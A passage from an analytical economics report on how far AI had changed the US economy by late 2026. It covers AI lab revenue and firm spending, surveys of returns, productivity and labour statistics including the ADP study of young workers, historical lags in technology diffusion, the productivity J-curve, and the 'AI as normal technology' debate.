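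The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts five technology companies' capital spending in 2025 at $412 billion, or 1.31 percent of US GDP, which implies a GDP of about $31.5 trillion. The two laboratories' sales of $108 billion a year equal 0.34 percent of that, but they sell worldwide, so Americans' spending on them is a smaller share. Their sales are roughly 0.1 percent of world output. Those sales exclude Google and other sellers of AI, but they are large for two companies that sold very little four years ago. Carollo and colleagues find that AI laboratories already account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output.

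Sales would have to keep growing quickly to become large relative to the economy. If they doubled every year, annual sales would reach $1.7 trillion by autumn 2030, or 5.5 percent of today's US GDP. If they grew by 50 percent each year, they would reach about $550 billion, or 1.7 percent.

AI revenue and spending showed signs of slower growth in late 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, after rising 144 percent the quarter before. (Growing 47 percent every quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year.) OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Ramp's customers increased their spending on AI by only 1.65 percent in October.

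Falling prices explain much of the slowdown in spending. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 around the beginning of September. Kharazian reports a further 21 percent fall over the month before his November update. If spending rises by 1.65 percent while prices fall by 21 percent, the number of tokens rises by about 29 percent. This estimate is rough because Ramp's spending figure also includes subscriptions and prices fell partly because firms chose weaker models, but use was clearly growing much faster than spending.

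Total spending also depends heavily on a few heavy users. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

| Ramp's customers, October 2026 | AI spending per employee per month |
|---|---|
| Median of the top 1 percent | $10,200 |
| Top 10 percent | $801 |
| Median firm | $16.32 |

Spending $10,200 a month on AI for each employee comes to about $122,000 a year, as much as many programmers earn. Most of the firms in the top 1 percent are start-ups and companies in technology, finance and technical services. Spending in this group is volatile. It fell 9.7 percent in August, which Ramp took as a possible warning, but by October it was well above its July level.

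Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer service's share has grown from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent, the best sign so far that heavy use is spreading beyond programming. Meanwhile, growth in the Census Bureau's adoption rate has sped up. The two trends are compatible if most new adopters are ordinary firms that spend very little. Whether AI has large effects by 2030 depends much more on how many of these firms raise their spending to the level of the top 10 percent than on how many more firms adopt it.

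### Do most firms see no return?

In Gordon's Fortune article, Ming Lu, an adviser at the investment firm KKR, makes a version of the popular claim that nearly every company uses AI and hardly any benefits. Citing McKinsey's 2026 survey, Lu writes that 88 percent of finance chiefs at the world's largest companies in effect answer "Not so much" when they describe AI's effect on profits. But later in the same article, 88 percent is the share of organisations that use AI.

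McKinsey's survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, only 36 percent of whom worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Benaich reports that 37 percent said AI had raised their organisation's operating profit at least a little. The often-quoted figure of 6 percent covers only "high performers", which attribute more than 5 percent of their profit to AI, so it doesn't show that the other 94 percent gained nothing. The profit figures are also respondents' estimates, and respondents can't know what profits would have been without AI.

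But the threshold for high performers is fairly low. A firm with sales of $1 billion, profits of $100 million and a wage bill of $400 million would have to save $5 million, or 1.25 percent of its wages, to add 5 percent to its profits. American workers estimate that AI already saves 2.2 percent of their hours. If this firm saved that share of its wage bill, it would gain $8.8 million before paying for the AI. The scarcity of high performers suggests that most firms haven't turned saved time into profit.

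Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported no effect. They ran the survey between November 2025 and January 2026, so most of those three years came before AI agents were very useful. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or by 2.25 percent in the United States, which is still only about 0.75 percent a year. Executives know their own firms well but have no special knowledge of what models will be able to do in 2028.

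In Britain, The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* summarises October 2026 research that combined a review of existing studies with interviews. It reports that 89 percent of organisations use AI, 46 percent have got beyond pilot projects, one in four has changed how people work, and 6 percent get at least 5 percent of their profits from it. The 6 percent figure looks like McKinsey's again, so it probably isn't separate evidence. Bytes, a technology company, commissioned the research and has an interest in the conclusion that firms should do more with AI.

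Still, the institute's explanation is consistent with trials of people working with AI. In one of its examples, programmers with AI tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30 percent more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. The institute estimates that making full use of AI could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to British productivity growth. That would be a big improvement for Britain, but far less than this report's definition of transformative change requires.

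AI can also bring benefits that don't show up in profits right away, or at all. American executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported gains mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from lower costs. Such gains take longer to appear in accounts. When competitors all use AI to cut costs, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices. Employees who use AI to finish early without telling their employer keep the time they save.

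### Value that nobody records

People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers and the internet at comparable stages (Wells, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, 2026), partly because they already had the computers, phones and internet connections they needed. Use among American adults under 65 rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by December 2025, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025).

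Much of this personal use costs little or nothing, so it hardly appears in GDP. Economists try to measure its value as consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to people and what they pay for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the American consumer surplus from generative AI was $172 billion a year in early 2026, up 54 percent from a year earlier. Such estimates usually depend on hypothetical questions, such as how much someone would have to be paid to give up a service, and the answers can be unreliable. If the estimate is accurate, the surplus is more than OpenAI and Anthropic together earn worldwide, but only about half a percent of US GDP. If it kept growing 54 percent a year, it would reach nearly $1 trillion by early 2030, or about 3 percent of today's US GDP.

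## What employment, output and price statistics show so far

If AI were already changing paid work on a large scale, official figures for output, jobs and prices should show some sign of it, although GDP may miss free use of AI. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on American jobs and productivity. They also document a surge of investment in data centres and higher prices for the things that go into them. Productivity growth has picked up, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

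### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

AI can add to output before anyone uses it, because construction firms and equipment makers earn money by building data centres. It also adds to output when a bank or hospital uses it to get more done with the same staff. Building data centres adds to growth only while spending on them keeps rising. If companies spend $900 billion on data centres two years running, that spending adds nothing to growth in the second year. Sustained growth of 10 percent a year would therefore have to come mainly from organisations using AI.

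So far, data-centre construction is much easier to see. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve review, puts plans for new American data centres at more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In the review's middle scenario, data-centre investment reaches an annual rate of over $880 billion by the end of 2027, more than 2 percent of GDP. Some of this investment may come late because the wait for certain gas turbines, which supply power to the sites, has grown from two years to more than five.

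Much of the money spent on American data centres goes to imports. A $10 million order of servers from Taiwan adds $10 million to American investment, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. The Federal Reserve (2026) estimates that about 90 percent of equipment for high-technology industries comes from abroad. Carollo and colleagues estimate that imports make up about half of spending on data centres, including the buildings.

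The US economy grew at an annualised 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Federal Reserve economists attribute about 0.73 points of that to AI investment, after subtracting 0.45 points for computer imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). An annualised 0.73 points is about 0.18 percent of output in the quarter itself, so the estimate is closer than it looks to Furman's figure of 0.3 percent in total for data centres. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes this kind of calculation and its weaknesses. The official categories don't separate AI from other technology, and investment in computers includes ordinary office machines.

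Soto and colleagues look for growth from the use of AI by comparing industries whose work is more and less exposed to it. Productivity seems to have grown faster in information, finance and professional services than in less exposed industries such as construction and hotels. But the trend in each group has stayed fairly steady over time. If AI were responsible, the gap between the two groups' growth rates should be widening.

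National accounts have no separate line for AI, which makes its effect on the economy hard to determine. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) therefore estimates that effect indirectly. AI raises productivity in the paper's main model, but the results from an alternative model are less robust. Output is particularly hard to measure in services, because statisticians often infer it from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to draft a contract in half the time and halves its fee, the client gets the same contract, but the firm's measured output may fall.

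### Prices

Building AI has pushed some prices up because data centres compete with other buyers for memory chips, circuit boards and storage. In the year to March 2026, American consumer prices for a category that includes video, audio and information-processing equipment rose by nearly 8 percent, according to 金融界. They had fallen by about 3 percent a year over the previous three years.

Software has become more expensive too. It makes up little more than 1 percent of consumer spending, but the Richmond Fed's *AI imprint on prices and inflation* reports that in one month it added over 0.15 percentage points to annual inflation, a record. For such a small category to add that much, its prices must rise roughly 15 percent. Part of this increase may be a measurement error, because the consumer price index the Federal Reserve follows does not adjust software for quality. If a $100 program gains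 an AI assistant and now costs $115, statisticians record 15 percent inflation, even if customers would have paid $130 for the new version.

Carollo and colleagues judge these effects to be modest but large enough to raise headline inflation. Their exact size is uncertain because tariffs, the Iran war and other factors were also raising prices in 2026 (Axios, *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*, 2026). Widespread use of AI should eventually put downward pressure on inflation by reducing firms' costs, but the Federal Reserve staff can't yet see that in the data.

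The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation* describes a model in which inflation can rise simply because people learn that productivity will be higher in future. Companies would bid up the price of memory chips in 2026 whether or not their hopes for AI were right, so higher prices are not evidence that AI is working.

### The latest productivity figures

The first official estimate, published on November 5, showed US labour productivity (output per hour worked) growing at an annualised 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, revised that to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020.

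The estimate of productivity growth for the quarter jumped from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, but these are annualised rates, which magnify small changes. Output per hour rose about 1.2 percent in the three months, and an upward revision of about 0.3 percent to the quarter's output accounts for nearly all of the jump. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the full year, so the other three quarters averaged only about 1.6 percent at an annualised rate.

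| Period | Annual growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to autumn 2026 | 2.4% |

Growth since 2019 has been clearly faster than in the 2010s and about average for the period since the Second World War. Growth in the latest year was about the same as in the rest of the period since 2019. For about half of that period, ChatGPT either did not exist or was used by very few firms. This supports Carollo and colleagues' view that something other than AI started the improvement.

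Labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment, without any growth in total factor productivity (TFP). GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* points out that building data centres adds a lot to output and needs few workers. Construction therefore also raises the country's output per hour, even if nobody outside the industry works more efficiently.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) that adjusts for how hard labour and capital are being used. When a half-empty restaurant fills up, the same cooks and tables produce more meals, so ordinary TFP rises even though nobody has learned to cook faster. The San Francisco measure tries to remove such swings. According to GSFM's commentary on 2025, it suggested that underlying productivity growth was slowing. AllMind reports that TFP more generally has grown by an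 average of 1.11 percent a year since ChatGPT's launch, compared with a historical average of 1.23 percent. The 0.12-point difference means little, but neither the San Francisco measure nor AllMind's figure suggests that AI has made the whole economy noticeably more efficient.

According to the December release, workers received 52.7 percent of output as pay, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Automation would produce a decline like this, because income would move from wages to the owners of the machines that replaced workers. But anything that raises profits faster than wages has the same effect, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether AI is the cause.

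### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The strongest sign of AI in employment data is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The study follows a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into fifths by how far language models could take over their tasks.

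Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). There is no comparable gap among experienced workers in the same occupations, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent.

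The study became known in August 2025 for a smaller relative fall of 13 percent, which came from a statistical model that removed shocks affecting a whole firm. By the simpler measure used now, the gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025 and has since widened by 4 percentage points.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. The decline in young workers' employment is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks, and does not appear in those where they mainly use it to help with tasks. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved, since it is hard to see why interest rates or remote work would produce that difference.

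#### Other possible causes

Factors other than AI may have reduced young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies stopped hiring heavily after the pandemic. Remote work may have made juniors harder to train, and school closures may have left graduates less prepared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations and find that leaving out computer occupations or technology firms makes little difference. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, after allowing for other features of those occupations.

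| Allowing for | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The interpretation depends on why education matters. If the pandemic damaged graduates' skills, the smaller, adjusted gap is more accurate. But if AI is best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

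The pandemic also distorts the starting point. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. A return to normal can explain only the first 13 points of that fall, because the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level.

The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 5.5 points. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19 percent figure is probably too high for all young Americans in such jobs.

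The timing also counts slightly against AI as the main cause. The gap grew by 15 points in the first 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, or almost half a point a month. It grew slightly more slowly over the next 11 months, by 4 points, although AI agents improved enormously and many more firms adopted them. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the decline to have sped up. Firms may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but the early fall would then reflect managers' expectations of AI rather than its capabilities.

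#### Studies that find less

In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' official records to information on which employers had adopted AI. They found a similar fall among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was unrelated to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were replacing junior staff directly, the firms that adopted it should have cut back most.

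Brynjolfsson and colleagues see problems with comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't. Adopters may differ in other ways, and surveys measure adoption badly. A firm without AI may also put off hiring because it expects to adopt AI soon, or because a rival that already has it is taking its customers. These objections are reasonable, but the Danish result still counts against the simplest explanation, in which a firm buys AI and then needs fewer junior workers.

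Martha Gimbel and colleagues examine whether the mix of occupations in the United States is changing unusually fast, and find that it has stayed stable. The usual way to measure such change is to compare each occupation's share of all workers at two dates, add up the sizes of the differences and halve the total. If clerks go from 10 to 8 percent of workers, nurses go from 5 to 7 percent and no other share changes, the mix has changed by 2 percentage points.

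This is good evidence against mass displacement, but the method would miss most of what the payroll study found. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them began in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19 percent shortfall in that group comes to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. The method would also miss an accounting firm replacing its juniors with experienced accountants, because the share of accountants would stay the same.

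Wages have not fallen in work exposed to AI, according to Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. A drop in demand for young workers would normally hold down their pay, but wages adjust slowly, and AI may take over the simple parts of a job while making the difficult parts more valuable. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which are large in many exposed occupations.

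Highfill and Samuels find the opposite pattern by age. In their main model, AI use in an industry is associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* is the most cautious, calling the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. This is slightly too cautious, because hiring of young people in exposed occupations has clearly weakened at the firms ADP covers, and AI is a plausible cause of part of the decline. The size of that part is unknown, and 19 percent is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate.

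### How large an effect would have to be

Productivity growth varies a good deal from year to year for reasons unrelated to technology. Suppose the annual rate typically strays from its average by 1.2 points (its standard deviation), and that the years are independent. An economist compares *n* recent years with the 12 years before the pandemic. As a rule of thumb, the rise in average growth stands out from chance if it exceeds

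2 × 1.2 × √(1/*n* + 1/12)

| Years of new data | Smallest rise that stands out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 1.4 points |
| 8 | 1.1 points |

By this standard, even the improvement of 0.8 points a year over the almost seven years since 2019 could be due to chance. The formula's result never falls below 0.7 points, however many years pass, because the earlier average is uncertain. Aggregate figures therefore could not confirm or refute Acemoglu's estimate of 0.1 points a year from AI, by 2030 or later. The Productivity Institute's 0.5 to 0.7 points for Britain would be just as hard to detect if British data vary as much. But if an economy were growing at 10 percent, the change would be clear within about a year.

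Even a rise that stands out may have causes other than AI, so comparisons between industries, firms or age groups are more useful than the national total, though each has problems.

Revisions to the productivity data add to the uncertainty. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. That 0.2-point increase is twice Acemoglu's estimate of AI's annual effect. The bureau first estimated productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9 percent, then raised the estimate to 5.2 percent. It must have since lowered that estimate, because it now calls 4.9 percent the highest figure since 2020.

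The data also arrive late. The first productivity estimate for a quarter normally comes out about five weeks after the quarter ends and is revised a month later. During the government shutdown in late 2025, the third-quarter release came two months late, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. Benchmark data for American manufacturing in 2022 and 2023 arrived only in November 2026. The newest productivity figures cover the months to September 2026, before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra existed. A boom that began in the autumn of 2030 would first appear in official productivity data in early 2031, and economists would argue for years about whether it was real.

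### Two readings of quiet statistics

Some economists think the lack of a visible effect on national productivity suggests that the gains from AI are small or that other steps in the work absorb them. About 45 percent of American workers were using AI for their jobs by mid-2026, and these economists argue that so much use should already have raised productivity if the technology were as powerful as its makers believe. Trials of people working with AI offer some support for this view, since large gains on one task often shrank to small gains on the whole job.

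Others think the effects have hardly begun. Soto and colleagues describe the economy as in a "buildout phase", in which investment comes before measurable gains, and Carollo and colleagues expect most of the change in the labour market to come later. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, thinks AI's effects won't show up in the statistics until companies move from cutting costs with AI to building new things with it. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics (2026) explains that measured productivity can even fall while firms reorganise.

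Workers estimate that AI saves them 2.2 percent of all working hours, which gives a rough test of the first reading. If every saved hour had turned into extra output since late 2022, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is too small to stand out in the statistics, so one would expect no clear effect even if the workers are right and no saved time is wasted. The first reading therefore infers too much from the lack of a clear effect. The statistics do rule out a large effect before autumn 2026, but hardly anyone still claims there was one.

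The share of working hours in which Americans use AI has grown by about 28 percent a year since 2024. If time savings grew at that pace, they would reach about 6.6 percent of working hours by the end of 2030. If all the time saved became extra output, AI would add roughly 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, a valuable gain but still hard to distinguish from a run of good years. If savings instead doubled every year, they would add more than 4 points in the year to mid-2028, which would be obvious without a statistical test.

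## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Electricity spread through factories for decades before productivity rose. Economists who think AI's effects have hardly begun often cite this history, and people who expect AI to take decades to transform society cite it too. How strongly it supports the prediction that AI will take decades depends on what caused the delay with electricity.

### Electric motors in steam factories

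The Stanford economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous in a short 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists were puzzled that computers were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly. In a longer version, *Computer and Dynamo*, David treats computers and dynamos (electric generators) as "general purpose engines" and looks for an explanation in the history of the dynamo.

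Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. Most factories were still laid out for steam power. One huge engine turned shafts, and belts running at a single speed carried the power to every machine. Owners spread the work over several floors to keep the machines close to the engine.

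A factory owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor changed little except the source of power. The shafts, belts and building stayed, and materials still moved around the factory in the order the shafts allowed. In the 1900s and 1910s, many owners tried "group drive", in which several motors each ran a cluster of machines through the existing shafts. The old engines and belts often stayed in place, unused. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, explains that these factories had more capital for each unit of output, which held down measured productivity.

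The large savings came from "unit drive", with a motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required and stop one for repair while the others ran. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be light and have a single storey. But an owner needed a new factory to get all these benefits. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David, who blamed the delay on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Electric factories appeared first in booming industries such as tobacco and transport equipment, where firms were building anyway. Electric lighting and motors reached half of their potential use only in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, and productivity growth then picked up.

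Old buildings alone could have delayed the switch to electric power for decades. If a factory lasts 40 years and owners electrify only when they rebuild, 2.5 percent of factories switch each year, and half have switched after 20 years. This calculation leaves out the time managers needed to learn how to run an electric factory.

As with electricity, productivity growth was slow to rise after computers arrived. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology, American output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, even though the world market for information technology was growing nearly twice as fast as the world economy. Productivity growth rose for about a decade from the mid-1990s. The delay was over 40 years, as long as electricity's, if measured from the first commercial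 computers of the early 1950s, but about 22 years if measured from the first personal computers of 1973. The choice of starting date can therefore determine whether technologies appear to raise productivity sooner than they used to.

### Adoption lags across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated each country's adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption there. Records of first use are incomplete, so they inferred adoption dates from how use grew later. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then level off, so a country where it is still rising steeply probably started late. American shipping figures, for example, fit an adoption date of 1813 for steam and motor ships, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. The same method gives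 1868 for Argentina and 1959 for Nigeria.

The average lag was 47 years (45 in the version Comin and Hobijn published in 2010). The median was lower, at 35 years, because some very slow cases pull up the average. The standard deviation was 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to any single technology. More than half of the variation came from differences between technologies and less than a fifth from differences between countries.

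Newer technologies also arrived faster. The lag shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented, a trend that had held for two centuries, since long before the internet. It can't continue in a straight line, because the lag was already down to 14 years for personal computers and would reach zero for technologies invented after about 2005.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and green energy, and found an average lag of 41 years.

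| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

AI looks most like the digital technologies near the bottom, but the shortest lags, those for mobile networks, don't measure how quickly people started using them. The data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, that is deployment rather than diffusion. The paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, which doesn't match its results. The only two technologies that recent, 3G and 4G, have average lags of 7 and 2 years.

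Solar power and electric cars seem to have spread slowly partly because the count starts with an early solar cell and a General Motors prototype, decades before either technology was cheap enough to sell widely. The figure for AI also depends on the starting date. AI took nearly 70 years to reach the public if the count starts with the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College where researchers set out to build thinking machines, but almost no time in rich countries if it starts with ChatGPT.

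Even an accurate lag would measure only when a technology arrives, not how much it is used. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, while falling further behind in how much they used them. Technologies that arrived quickly have often been used only lightly, as AI has been so far in most firms. The averages of 41 and 47 years cover arrival in all countries, while the United States usually adopts early, and they leave out the reorganisation that follows, so they are not forecasts of when AI will affect American productivity.

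### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics, because statisticians record a firm's spending on a machine as investment but usually don't record the months its staff spend working out new procedures. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out the consequences in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

Imagine a firm whose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. After a year, it adopts AI and takes ten people off their normal work for two years to redesign procedures and train their colleagues. Production falls to $9 million a year. The ten people are developing a better way of working, but nobody buys it, so it doesn't count as output. In the fourth year they go back to their old jobs, and everyone produces 15 percent more than before.

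| Year | Goods produced | Value of redesign work | Measured growth per worker | Growth with redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0m | – | – | – |
| 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $11.5m | – | 28% | 15% |

Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, tracing roughly a J on a graph. Productivity doesn't really fall in year 2, and the official figures show nearly twice the real gain in year 4. They also overstate total factor productivity (TFP). Statisticians don't count the $2 million the firm spent on new procedures as capital, so they treat the entire extra $1.5 million a year as greater efficiency, though part of it is an ordinary return on that investment. But for computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American TFP was about 16 percent higher at the end of 2017 than the official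 figures showed.

In the example's third year, the firm is still spending $1 million on redesign, but measured growth is correct, because unmeasured spending hides growth only while that spending is rising. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years, American firms would need to end up spending about 3 percent of GDP, or over $900 billion, more per year on reorganisation than when they started. Only about a fifth of AI adopters in McKinsey's survey had redesigned whole workflows, so spending on that scale is unlikely. The J-curve could be hiding a modest gain from AI in 2026, but it is unlikely to be hiding a transformation.

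### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on David's history in their essay of April 2025. They describe several limits on how fast AI can spread.

How quickly a technology spreads depends partly on how fast organisations change. Electric factories needed different buildings, managers, hiring and training, and firms learned what worked by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to go through something similar with AI. Their reading of what happened is fair, but they put more weight on learning than David did in the passage about serviceable old plants.

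Caution also slows adoption where mistakes are dangerous. The two had earlier examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think this caution is justified. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly recognising cases that doctors had already found.

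They also argue that some knowledge comes only from use. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers had to collect experience on real roads and could expand each trial only as far as safety allowed. Much of what a company knows is unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately at each company, and privacy rules limit how much of it AI developers can see. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, identifies this need to learn from use as a central assumption behind slow forecasts. The argument is much weaker if developers can build sufficiently general AI in a laboratory.

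#### Later clarifications

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to correct misreadings of their thesis. Asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They wrote that AI often speeds up work that earlier software had already made fast, without removing the real bottlenecks. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may become more productive without anyone being better off. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and said this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.

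Narayanan and Kapoor see the economy of 2026 as support for their view. They discussed the economy in May in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson had agreed with them about jobs, because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed easy to automate. But someone who expects AI to transform the economy in 2029 would also expect ordinary figures in early 2026, so these figures can't settle the dispute.

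Thompson disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers. They accept that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm, and they rely on better defences instead. This is an important exception to their slow timeline, since AI could change computer security by 2030 even if offices hardly changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position on AI research. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended their framework as correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past, though he denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses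 to AI*, announced a research organisation that will, among other things, look for early warnings. They report that in their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI capabilities do.

Adding the new condition was honest, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because defenders of the forecast can say that a break has occurred if society changes quickly. The claim about 2027 is more useful because it has a date. So far, its predictions about output and employment look right, and those about mathematics look wrong.

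### Where AI differs

Critics have attacked the analogy between AI and earlier technologies more than the history. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute is about whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can. That can't be the whole dispute about 2030, because an AI with every human ability would still need permission to use those abilities. On the other side, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), the text of a talk at a history conference, calls people's adoption of AI so normal that it is boring.

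AI avoids the delay that David emphasised most, waiting for buildings to wear out, because it reaches offices over networks and computers they already have. But firms can still repeat the mistake of group drive. A company that has AI draft every report but keeps all the old meetings and approvals pays for both systems.

AI can also do some of the work of installing it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. An AI agent can connect a company's databases, write down its procedures and answer employees' questions. Adaptation could take months instead of years if technical work of this kind causes most of the delay, but a better agent will help much less if most of the delay comes from deciding who loses a budget or a job.

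New firms might avoid that problem by starting without the old departments, but their effect depends on how quickly they grow. Suppose firms built around AI produce 1 percent of an industry's output, are twice as productive as the others, and double their share every year. After four years they would produce 16 percent, and would have added about 2 percentage points a year to the industry's productivity growth. Even if they were ten times as productive, they would add less than 4 points a year, because the old firms would still produce the other 84 percent. New firms could therefore cause a boom by 2030, but growth of 10 percent would require them to take over most of an industry, or the old firms to change too.

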